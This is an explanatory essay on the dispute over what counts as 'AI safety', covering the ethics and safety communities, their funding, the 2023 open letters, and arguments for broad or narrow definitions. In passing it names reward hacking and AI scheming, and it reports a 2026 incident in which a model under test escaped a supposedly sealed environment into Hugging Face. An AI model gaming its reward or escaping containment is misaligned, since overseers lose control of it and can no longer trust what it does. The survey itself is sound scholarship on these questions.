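# The Dispute over What Counts as "AI Safety": Present Harms, Catastrophic Risks and Credit for Developers

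## The two communities and what the label brings them

AI safety is the field of research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence. People inside and outside the field disagree about which harms belong to it. Some researchers study present harms, which AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, sexual deepfakes, loss of privacy, misinformation and dangerous advice from chatbots. Others study catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on a very large scale, for instance if someone used a model to help make a mass-casualty weapon or if humans lost control of AI systems. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or permanent ruin. Both groups claim the word "safety" for their work, and the label matters because work that carries it tends to attract grants, government hearings and public credit.

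Much of the argument concerns two kinds of work that AI companies do. Alignment work tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Content moderation uses training, filters and rules to stop a model or service from producing or spreading unwanted material. A company can use the same method for both, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, so outsiders who hear that it has improved "safety" often can't tell which kind of work it means.

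### Where the communities came from

In November 2022, Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing researcher who had recently joined OpenAI for a year to work on safety, told an audience in Texas that he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were rough synonyms. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024) retells the story in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and calls the quip overly pointed but truer than one might wish.

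The ethics community grew out of research on algorithmic bias. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) also traces it to machine ethics, critical theory and science and technology studies (the social study of how science and technology get made). Its watchwords are fairness, accountability and transparency. In practice, that means looking for bias in data and models, working out who must answer for an automated decision, and making such decisions understandable to the people they affect. A typical researcher might ask whether a hiring program turns away qualified women, and what recourse those women have. The community's two main conferences both date from 2018. They are FAccT, named after the three watchwords, and AIES, on AI, ethics and society. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sorted the papers from both and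 found far more on discrimination, exclusion and toxic output than on any other subject.

The safety community has an older worry behind it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate the people who made them. Its modern form owes most to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines far more intelligent than humans as a threat to human existence. In 2016 Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, and several colleagues turned such worries into an engineering agenda, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, list its five problems:

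- Negative side effects: a system does damage on the way to its goal.
- Reward hacking: a system collects its reward without doing the job.
- Scalable oversight: people have to supervise more work, or harder work, than they can check piece by piece.
- Safe exploration: a system that learns by trial and error must not try anything disastrous.
- Robustness to distributional shift: a system has to cope when the world stops resembling its training data.

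The list doesn't mention extinction, and an engineer could meet all five problems in a cleaning robot. Roytburg and Miller nonetheless connect the agenda to the philosophers, linking side effects, for example, to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which wrecks everything else in the process. Still, people with no interest in catastrophe could use a good deal of even the "catastrophe" side's founding agenda.

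Safety research has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of it first appears as preprints or as posts on web forums such as LessWrong. To collect safety papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore had to go to the websites of organizations and individual researchers. Their list includes nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and university centers, but also OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta, which are among the leading producers of safety research and whose own products raise the concern.

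The two communities also have different sources of funding. Safety research has relied on supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with one's money or career, and of longtermism, the view that today's choices should give heavy weight to the interests of people in the far future. Open Philanthropy, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna set up on effective altruist principles, has been one of the field's main funders. In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a safety nonprofit. The ethics community's funding is harder to trace to a few donors. Many of its researchers hold university posts, and others have worked on ethics teams at technology companies.

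The two communities overlap more than this account suggests. Among 4,564 authors with at least two papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection, 51% had a mixed record. That figure probably overstates the overlap, since the method counted keywords, and one term from each side's list was enough to make an author "mixed". Individual researchers also cross between the communities. The philosopher Émile Torres wrote about AI safety for years before turning to ethics and becoming one of the safety community's harshest critics. In 2022, Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen presented a paper at AIES, an ethics venue, on how present-day AI could add to existential risk.

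Many people fit neither description. Bristow and colleagues point out that views also divide over whether companies hold too much power, whether anyone should release powerful models openly, and whether recent progress is significant, and that a person's answer to one of these questions doesn't determine their answers to the others. They also object to the labels, because longtermism is itself a position in ethics and because limiting "safety" to extinction would exclude harms such as a wrongful arrest based on a faulty face match.

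### How the dispute became public in 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated March 22, 2023, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. By early May it had 27,565 signatures. The signatories asked whether humanity should build nonhuman minds that might replace it, but they also asked about propaganda and job losses. Their requests to governments included watermarks for synthetic media, liability for harm that AI causes, and public funding for "technical AI safety research".

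The letter's first footnote, offered as evidence of "profound risks", listed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* alongside a paper from the other community, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which had criticized the race to build ever larger language models. Its four authors did not welcome the citation. In a reply quoted at length in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They wanted attention on the companies building the systems, which in their view were exploiting people now, centralizing power and increasing inequality. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI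 experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. In its FAQ about the letter, the institute acknowledged discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power as harms of existing AI. So both sides accepted that present harms exist, but they disagreed about what should come first and about whether a warning of "powerful digital minds" helps or hurts the people whom AI already harms.

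On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though no leader of Meta. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 names. The press release also called it crucial to address the damage AI was already doing, but people quoted the statement, which did not mention that damage.

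Critics responded to the statement within days. Sætra and Danaher (2023) collected some of the reactions in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. The law professor Ryan Calo wanted time and attention for privacy, bias and environmental effects, because these things "are actually happening". The computer scientist Mark Riedl observed that research funding and attention are limited. Joanna Bryson, who works on AI ethics and policy, called the statement an attempt to interfere with regulation.

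In June, Nature's editors joined the dispute with *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, arguing that doomsday talk serves technology companies. Price and Connelly (2023) published a rebuttal, *Nature and the Machines*, the following month. Huw Price had signed the pause letter and co-founded a Cambridge center for the study of existential risk. In August, Brauner and Chan (2023) took neither side in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, arguing in TIME that people who fear a catastrophe should talk about present harms too.

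### What the label brings

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of the community around the label. Ahmed and colleagues describe the safety community as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They examine its online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. In their account, these activities reinforce one another. For example, a student finds a forum, gets career advice through it, takes a job at an AI company, and writes papers that are then shared on the forum. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine the ethics community in comparable depth, so their study can show how the safety community gained influence, but not that the ethics community lost any as a result.

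Grants are the most obvious benefit of the label. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, put large sums into longtermist causes, including AI safety, before FTX went bankrupt and the fund dissolved. Shazeda Ahmed, the study's lead author, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the fund paid for computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching and do research. She said some of the professors thought of it as just another grant and did not ask what ideas lay behind it.

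The label also helps people get a hearing from governments. Ahmed and colleagues report that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic turned to the safety community for solutions as existential risk became a regular subject in the news. In the conversation with Hendrix, the social scientist Jacob Metcalf said that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress, though he gave no breakdown, and asked how much attention that takes up. Governments have also used the word "safety" in the names of their own bodies, such as Britain's AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute.

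The dispute also involves jobs. In the months around the pause letter, technology companies were dismissing ethics staff. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft had cut its entire ethics and society team, which had advised product groups on possible harms, though the company kept an office for high-level AI policy. Twitter's ethics researchers rushed to release months of work before Musk took over because they expected him to eliminate their team. Microsoft's cut was part of a general layoff of about 10,000 people, so it doesn't prove that safety researchers replaced ethics staff. But a researcher who had just lost a job studying bias, and then saw company chiefs sign a statement about extinction, might well have connected the two.

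The picture is more mixed for publication. The safety community built its own channels outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that it lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. The ethics community has peer-reviewed conferences, but critics of the industry describe difficulty getting some work published. Metcalf and Jenna Burrell, who edited the journal issue that included Ahmed's study, gathered papers about power in AI that had struggled to find a publisher. According to Metcalf, earlier reviewers had told some of the contributors, in effect, not to name power.

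Companies gain reputation from the label. De et al. (2026), who examine how AI companies write about safety, argue that it becomes less a shared duty than a "strategic discourse" that the actors with the most resources can use to steer public opinion and regulation. This sort of analysis can show what a company wants readers to believe, but not whether they believe it.

### Two definitions and two charges

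In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) state a broad definition of AI safety: a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce the harms that AI systems cause, whatever the scale of those harms. They call this the Safety Conception and note that it fits poorly with the way many safety researchers and organizations talk.

A narrow definition of AI safety covers only, or mainly, work on catastrophic risk. Häggström, for example, writes that AI safety is mainly characterized by a focus on existential risk. This is narrower than it needs to be, since an AI-assisted attack that killed a million people would be a catastrophe without threatening the species. Häggström is describing how researchers divide their labor, and he says he is closer to the safety side.

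Suppose a company trains its image generator to refuse requests for sexual pictures of real people. This is safety work under the broad definition, but under the narrow one it is content moderation, which is useful and perhaps urgent. If the same company trains a chatbot to refuse to help with a biological weapon, that is safety work under both definitions, even though the technique may be nearly identical.

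Critics object to each definition. One objection, the diversion charge, is that narrow definitions and talk of catastrophe take attention and funding away from present harms. On this view, people whom AI systems already harm get less help because others are preoccupied with a disaster that may never happen.

Critics of broad definitions argue that they let developers earn a reputation for safety through work that does little about catastrophic risk. A company can then present better content moderation as progress on "safety" while making no progress on the gravest dangers. This is a form of safetywashing, which means presenting work as a contribution to safety when it contributes little or nothing.

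The diversion charge is a claim about cause and effect, so the best evidence would be a comparison. Experimenters can have some people read about extinction and others not, then ask both groups how much they care about bias or misinformation. This would test whether attention shifts, but not whether money does. Testing that requires records of grants, laws and government budgets from before and after 2023, and some idea of what would have happened without the letters. Counts of papers and co-authors can show whether one field grew while the other shrank, but two fields can also grow together, or shrink together for reasons unrelated to either.

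Evaluating the charge about credit requires examining first what developers count as safety work, and then how much staff, money and computing power they put into it, as reported by the company or estimated by outsiders. Outside measurement matters because a company could report higher scores on a "safety" benchmark when its models have only become more capable in general. Since the charge concerns reputation, it also requires evidence that someone, such as a customer, a legislator or an independent rater, gives a company credit for the broader kind of work.

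## Arguments over where the boundary should run

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a detailed case for the broad definition. They say the definition matters because a field's boundaries affect what its researchers read, whom they work with, and whom governments listen to.

### The definition people profess and the one they apply

Many safety researchers would probably accept the broad definition, but people don't always apply the definitions they accept. A hiring committee may sincerely believe that it picks the best candidates, yet pick people from the same four universities every year. Philosophers distinguish the manifest concept, which people think they are applying, from the operative concept, which determines how they actually sort cases. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the operative concept of AI safety is often narrower than the manifest one.

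People who argue that "AI safety" is used narrowly mostly rely on quotations. Wikipedia's article on AI safety starts with accidents, misuse and other harm, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. An influential 2021 paper by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defines the field "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". These quotations show that prominent people use the term narrowly, but not how many others do.

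*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) describes the frameworks in which leading developers set out when a model has become dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. The frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most have no trigger for discrimination. The two exceptions are NVIDIA's framework, which requires an ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

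Harding and Kirk-Giannini contrast their own Safety Conception with two rivals. Under one of them, the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is exclusively or mainly about catastrophic risk from future systems. The word "future" makes this definition narrower than a focus on catastrophic risk requires. A biologist who tests whether a chatbot already on sale could help someone make a pathogen is working on catastrophic risk from a current system.

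The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which means identifying hazards, estimating how likely each one is, and recommending ways to reduce the risk. This would exclude some of the best-known work on catastrophic risk, including Bostrom's philosophical arguments about superintelligence, attempts to put a probability on catastrophe, and proposals to license large models, because none of these uses an engineer's methods.

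### Two tests and three imaginary communities

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering, a method for deciding what a word ought to mean, given what people need it for. They want a concept of AI safety that explains why the field's typical research projects belong together and helps to reduce the harm that AI does.

Critics of defining AI safety only in terms of catastrophe point out that much of the field's technical work applies to any kind of harm. Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model turns inputs into outputs, could uncover either bias or scheming. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of what was in its training text. A definition limited to catastrophe would therefore split up much of the existing work, counting only some of it as safety.

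The same techniques do serve both kinds of research, but both definitions sort research by its aim. Pharmacists and perfumers both need chemistry, yet they work in different fields. Someone who prefers a narrow definition can count interpretability as safety research when it aims to catch a model plotting against its operators, but not when it aims to make a lending model fairer. The goal of preventing AI catastrophe also unifies a set of projects. The two sides disagree partly about which projects are typical of the field, so testing a definition against typical projects can't settle much.

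For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities:

- In the Safe Scenario, the community ranks projects by how much AI harm they can be expected to prevent, and governments consult anyone who knows how to prevent such harm.
- In the Catastrophic Scenario, only the prevention of catastrophic harm from future systems counts, both for ranking projects and for choosing experts.
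- In the Engineering Scenario, all harms count, but only if the project or the expert uses engineering methods.

They conclude that the first community would prevent the most harm. The other two automatically give some useful projects lower priority and exclude some knowledgeable people. They add that technical work is easier to do and check on existing systems. In the Catastrophic Scenario, a researcher who experiments on today's models has to argue that the lessons will carry over to future ones. Two people could run much the same experiment, but only the one who already believed in the catastrophic framing would bother to make that argument and so get the work counted as safety.

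The point about existing systems is a good objection to the word "future" but not to the word "catastrophic", because a biologist testing today's chatbot for catastrophic risks is studying a real system.

### Who ranks the projects

The Safe Scenario's win is unsurprising, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that its members rank projects by the harm they prevent. A community that chooses well from every project can hardly do worse than one that chooses well from only some of them. But a definition determines only which projects belong to the field, not which of them get funded. A broadly defined field could still hand out its money by fashion, by ease of measurement or by what pleases donors.

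The comparison is also uneven because it includes human failings in the Catastrophic Scenario but not in the Safe Scenario. These failings include gatekeeping by believers and companies' use of talk about distant catastrophe for safetywashing. A fairer comparison would give both communities ordinary funders and companies.

Even honest funders would struggle to rank projects on their merits. Suppose one project would reliably spare 500 people a wrongful denial of medical care, while another would lower the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people by one in a million. The second saves 1,000 lives in expectation. If the true reduction is one in a billion, it saves one. Nobody can measure the difference between those two probabilities, so two funders could rank the projects differently and both believe they had followed the evidence. If projects on existing systems are easier to check,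 as the two philosophers say, funders who prefer checkable results will drift toward present harms whether or not those harms deserve priority.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophe. They reply that in the Safe Scenario, work on catastrophic risk loses only its automatic priority and will still come first if it prevents more harm than other work. They say in parentheses that they suspect it doesn't, in which case the Catastrophic Scenario is the more dangerous of the two.

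The logic holds, since a broad definition doesn't entail neglect. But people who worry about neglect mostly fear that funders and companies will set priorities badly, and the reply assumes that they will set them well. The remark in parentheses won't reassure them either, because it suggests that work on catastrophe would lose priority in a community run by people who share the two philosophers' judgment. That judgment may be right, but then the disagreement is about how likely and how preventable a catastrophe is, which no definition can resolve.

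### What the broad definition leaves out

Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge limits to their definition. Questions of power and legitimacy don't reduce to harm. If a city hands its housing decisions to a system that makes fewer mistakes than the officials did, residents could still object that nobody gave the system, or the company behind it, the right to decide. The same goes for transparency, if people who lose out from an automated decision deserve an explanation whether or not it improves the system. Accountability, they say, aims mainly at justice for people whom AI has already harmed. Fairness is a doubtful case because scholars disagree about whether anyone can measure it.

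That covers a lot of what the ethics community does. If its members joined a field that counted only harm reduction, they would have to leave some of their work out or describe it in terms that don't fit.

The recommendations are more concrete. Research on social and catastrophic harms should appear at the same conferences and in the same journals, and if existing ones can't accommodate both, researchers should found new ones. People who study toxic language should follow interpretability research, and people who study deception by AI should learn from work on misinformation. Funders should consider projects that don't mention catastrophe. AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

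Shared conferences may achieve less than hoped, because groups can share venues while still talking past each other, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "compartmentalized coexistence". Merging teams can make cuts harder to notice. When Microsoft cut its ethics and society team, outsiders could see what had gone because the team had a name. The manager of a merged team can drop either half of its work without announcing it.

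### The case for a narrow definition

People who want a narrow definition, or at least separate names, have often made their case in interviews and online posts. In Albergotti (2024), *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Yudkowsky says that keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to make fair loans are different projects that need different names, and that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently.

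One argument for defining "AI safety" narrowly is that work on catastrophic risks is neglected. In *AI Safety and Neighboring Communities*, a guide for newcomers, Sam Bowman (2022) explains that effective altruists pay so much attention to global catastrophes because other people often neglect them relative to how much good the work could do. The tenth person to work on a problem usually adds more than the thousandth. But if "AI safety" covers everything, a donation to it may not add anyone to the neglected problem. Bowman complained that the term was "extremely vague" and that many projects and funders using it had little to do with civilization-ending disasters. The guide predates the open letters and the government institutes, so the problem may no longer be as neglected as it was.

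Bowman also describes a difference in political method, which the argument from shared laboratory techniques doesn't cover. For most present harms, American or European rules can help even if no other country adopts them. A bank in Ohio that has to audit its lending model will treat Ohio applicants better. A global catastrophe could start in any laboratory, so rules in one place don't remove the danger, and they may handicap the most careful laboratories. He says this is partly why safety researchers try to stay out of partisan fights and build coalitions, while the ethics community is openly political and often adversarial toward big technology companies. Two groups with different strategies could reasonably want to keep separate identities.

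The third consideration is accountability. Albergotti, who covers technology for Semafor, compares AI safety to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency that protects workers from physical harm. Nobody asks that agency to also prevent workplace discrimination or retrain people who have lost their jobs. He argues that no agency or profession can attend to every effect of AI, and that the people guarding against a nuclear disaster shouldn't also be checking the ethnic diversity of generated images.

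This is a sensible argument for dividing the labor, but not for reserving the word "safety" for either group. The United States has a separate agency for workplace discrimination, with its own name and budget. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, recommends that people who are talking about deepfakes say "deepfakes". His advice would do more for accountability than either definition, because a company that reported its spending on each kind of harm would be easy to check, whatever it called the total.

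In early 2024, someone who had attended a meeting of a White House advisory committee told Albergotti that a broad definition lumped content moderation together with less partisan matters such as bioweapons, so conservatives might come to see all of AI safety as "woke AI". David Krueger, who researches existential risk and was a founding research director at Britain's AI Safety Institute, thinks something like this has since happened. He writes in *Alignment and safety part one* that the Trump administration and technology interests have used AI safety's association with "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction, though he isn't sure how well this has worked.

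Yudkowsky goes further and guesses that bias researchers are broadening the word on purpose, to end efforts to prevent extinction. He offers no evidence for this in the article, and it doesn't fit the history very well. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", told Albergotti that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had always used "safety" broadly, and that the British government was the one trying to narrow it. Krueger remembers it differently. He thinks people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern respectable by including things like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. If he is right, their own side chose the broad meaning that some members of that community were complaining about by 2024.

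### Changing the question

Nelson had already joined the argument in July 2023 with *AI safety on whose terms?*, an editorial in Science written with the philosopher Seth Lazar (Lazar and Nelson, 2023). They observed that Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on AI models, and that companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current systems. They mainly criticized the field's methods, writing that its technical agenda could not answer the critical questions and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit either current or potential dangers.

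A sociotechnical approach studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. If a hospital uses a model to decide which patients need urgent care, a purely technical study might measure the model's error rate, while a sociotechnical one would also examine whether nurses can overrule the model and what happens to them if they do. The approach also applies to catastrophic risks. A company could have an excellent test for dangerous capabilities and still release a model that fails it if a competitor is about to launch.

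A sociotechnical approach brings back some of what a definition based on harm leaves out. After a November 2023 workshop at Stanford for safety and ethics researchers, Lazar, one of the organizers, said that the best hope lay in combining technical work with an understanding of incentives and power, according to the Stanford McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society. Some people concerned with catastrophic risks agree. In a talk titled *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger said that ethics researchers had relevant expertise in governance and that, as far as he could tell, nobody in his own community really understood that expertise. He and Kirk-Giannini both co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025).

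Funders who agree on a method still have to decide how to divide their budgets. One persuaded by Lazar and Nelson would know to hire sociologists, but not whether they should study hospitals or AI companies.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh tries to avoid a choice between present harms and catastrophic risks by arguing that present harms could themselves add up to an existential catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two paths. On the decisive path, the catastrophe comes from one abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent machine. On the accumulative path, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

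The accumulative path has four steps. A local failure or abuse occurs. Its effects spread through connected systems such as markets, governments and armed forces. Disruptions from different sources then amplify one another. Finally, the connected systems pass a threshold, after which even a modest shock can bring them down.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER" (manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement). In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Because years of disinformation have destroyed trust, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into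 wars.

If this is plausible, even someone who cares only about existential risk has a reason to fund work on misinformation and surveillance. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses the same idea to argue that job losses and declining shared prosperity belong on the safety agenda. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) extends it to everyday use, where harm may build up over many interactions even if no single event clearly breaks a rule.

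Past civilizations have collapsed without the collapse being permanent for humanity, which casts doubt on the scenario. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show that a shock can spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent, and most of those economies recovered. The scenario also depends heavily on its trigger, a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, which would count as catastrophic under almost any narrow definition, with or without the deepfakes.

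Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario only makes things worse. People in it rarely notice the decline and organize against it, though people have often done so in the past. Kasirzadeh does allow for temporary recoveries, and in one passage citizens resist surveillance, but the government responds with more of it. Jedlička doesn't think his objection makes the future safe, since fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives. But it weakens the inference from many present harms to one final collapse.

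If a harm belongs to AI safety whenever it might contribute to a collapse, almost any harm qualifies, and the narrow definition becomes about as broad as the broad one. Some threshold would have to determine which harms count, and Kasirzadeh leaves setting thresholds to later work. For some people who study present harms, the argument also includes those harms for the wrong reason. Silva and Oduro regard racism against Black people as already catastrophic, so on their view nobody should have to show that it might bring down civilization before a safety researcher takes an interest.

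Even this attempt to unify the field divides the work. Kasirzadeh wants centralized control of the most advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of separate bodies that watch particular sectors for accumulating damage, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the banking system. Albergotti could accept most of this. In a later article, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), Kasirzadeh relies less on the prospect of collapse and argues that focusing on a single extreme scenario sidelines the engineers who are already fixing today's unreliable systems. This is a simpler argument for a broad field, and it doesn't depend on what happens in 2040. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews the field's literature and likewise calls for a pluralistic conception of AI safety.

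### Separate names

The other way to avoid the dispute is to use separate names for different kinds of work. Bowman lists five names for work on civilization-ending risk alone: AI safety, AI alignment, AGI safety, AI existential safety and AI x-risk. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human abilities in all areas.) According to Krueger, people popularized "AI existential safety" to fight the dilution of "AI safety". Häggström wants to drop an older pair of names, "short-term" and "long-term" safety, because many experts now expect the critical breakthrough within years.

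The term "AI security" has also become popular, including with governments. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attacks. They compare this to sending a message, where a simple checksum will reveal that noise has garbled it, but stopping an enemy from altering it takes cryptography. They argue that clear boundaries help funders allocate money and lawmakers write suitable rules, which may well be true. But their boundary places both a biased medical system and a rogue superintelligence under safety, and a criminal who tricks a chatbot into writing malicious code under security, so it doesn't separate present harms from catastrophic risks.

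*The difference between AI safety and responsible AI* proposes the term "responsible AI" in place of "AI safety", arguing that harm depends on how people apply the technology. This reasoning fits a biased lending program better than a system that pursues goals its makers never intended, because the fault there lies in the system itself.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that anyone who creates a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever they call it, will lose sight of what it has in common with other work. That seems too strong. Cardiology has its own name, journals and conferences, but it is still part of medicine. "AGI safety" could likewise be a specialty within a broad field of AI safety, which would give Yudkowsky the different names he wants.

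No one can guarantee that the terms "alignment" and "safety" will always be used as they are now. A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff." Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

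## The two charges set out as arguments

One charge is that talk of catastrophe takes something away from people whom AI already harms. The other is that companies get credit they haven't earned. Clearer names would show who works on what, but they wouldn't settle either charge. Most people who make these charges do so in editorials, interviews and forum posts and rarely state their premises, so it isn't obvious what evidence would count for or against either charge.

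### How critics make the diversion charge

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two arguments in Nature's June 2023 editorial. The first is that frightening talk about all-powerful AI makes countries race to build it, which brings companies investment, weakens the case for regulating them and raises the danger of a war fought with AI weapons. The second is that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists run the discussion while others go unheard. The editors also likened the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand, which suggests that somebody is distracting the public on purpose.

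Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, has made that accusation outright. According to Swoboda and colleagues, she told a human rights conference in June 2023 that the extinction story was a diversion tactic, and that the people telling it were also putting large sums into AI companies.

Gebru's co-author Emily Bender and the researcher Alex Hanna also blame the research behind the warnings. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they argue that company laboratories publish pseudoscientific reports that direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios, while police arrest the wrong people based on a face match and scheduling software deprives workers of wages they are owed. Horgan, in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, summarizes the pair's later book, which calls warnings of doom a clever kind of hype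 that implies that AI has extraordinary powers and that the public must rely on the people who make it.

Five bioethicists make a longer academic case in *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024). They argue that extinction makes headlines, so people give it too much weight and pay less attention to immediate threats. They also see a conflict of interest when people who profit from AI lead the public debate about its ethics. As examples of neglected harms, they cite a preliminary study in which GPT-4 recommended different treatment depending on a patient's race or gender, and a lawyer whom a US court fined $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. They add that it would be inconsistent to halt AI over the risk of extinction while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections.

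Jecker and colleagues don't measure attention, though, and one of their figures points the other way. They cite a 2023 poll of 1,600 scientists in which 58% worried that AI tools could entrench bias and 55% that the tools could make fraud easier. If talk of extinction was crowding out such worries, it hadn't got very far with these scientists. (The poll asked about AI in research, so worries about research were bound to come up.)

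Their conclusion, that people should take existential risk seriously alongside everything else, is also milder than the charge usually sounds. The press release, University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, is much blunter and accuses tech leaders and "spotlight-seeking luminaries" of monopolizing the discussion. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) is also mild, arguing that because resources are limited, policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks while still making sure they understand the existential one. Someone could accept this advice about priorities without believing that anybody has diverted anything.

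### Motives and effects

The accusation about motives came back in the autumn of 2026, after people at AI companies issued new warnings. Serazio (2026) argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning about extinction can also advertise the product's power. Alexander (2026) replied in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that researchers with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Alexander also pointed out that Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

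This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but many critics' arguments don't depend on insincerity. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that many people who warn of extinction believe what they say, and cites the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who says that such claims may create a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it. Even a true warning can draw attention away from other problems. Alexander mostly succeeds in refuting stories about companies' intentions, but evidence about intentions doesn't show what effects the warnings have.

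Ball also complains that talk of rogue machines diverts blame. In 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly sealed environment escaped and got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. News reports said the model had "gone rogue". Ball prefers the account of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards, accidentally left a route to the internet, and lacked proper security. Three years earlier, Bender and Hanna had called machines "going rogue" a fantasy. Mitchell may well be right about who was at fault, but people who fear losing control of AI have always expected human carelessness to play a part, so the incident is a poor example of a fantasy distracting from a real problem.

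Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, answers the Nature editorial with a rule from risk management: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, which Price treats as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might wipe out humanity. People who want to set the danger aside would have to show that the risk is below that limit, and Price thinks Nature's editors couldn't possibly have had the expertise to do so.

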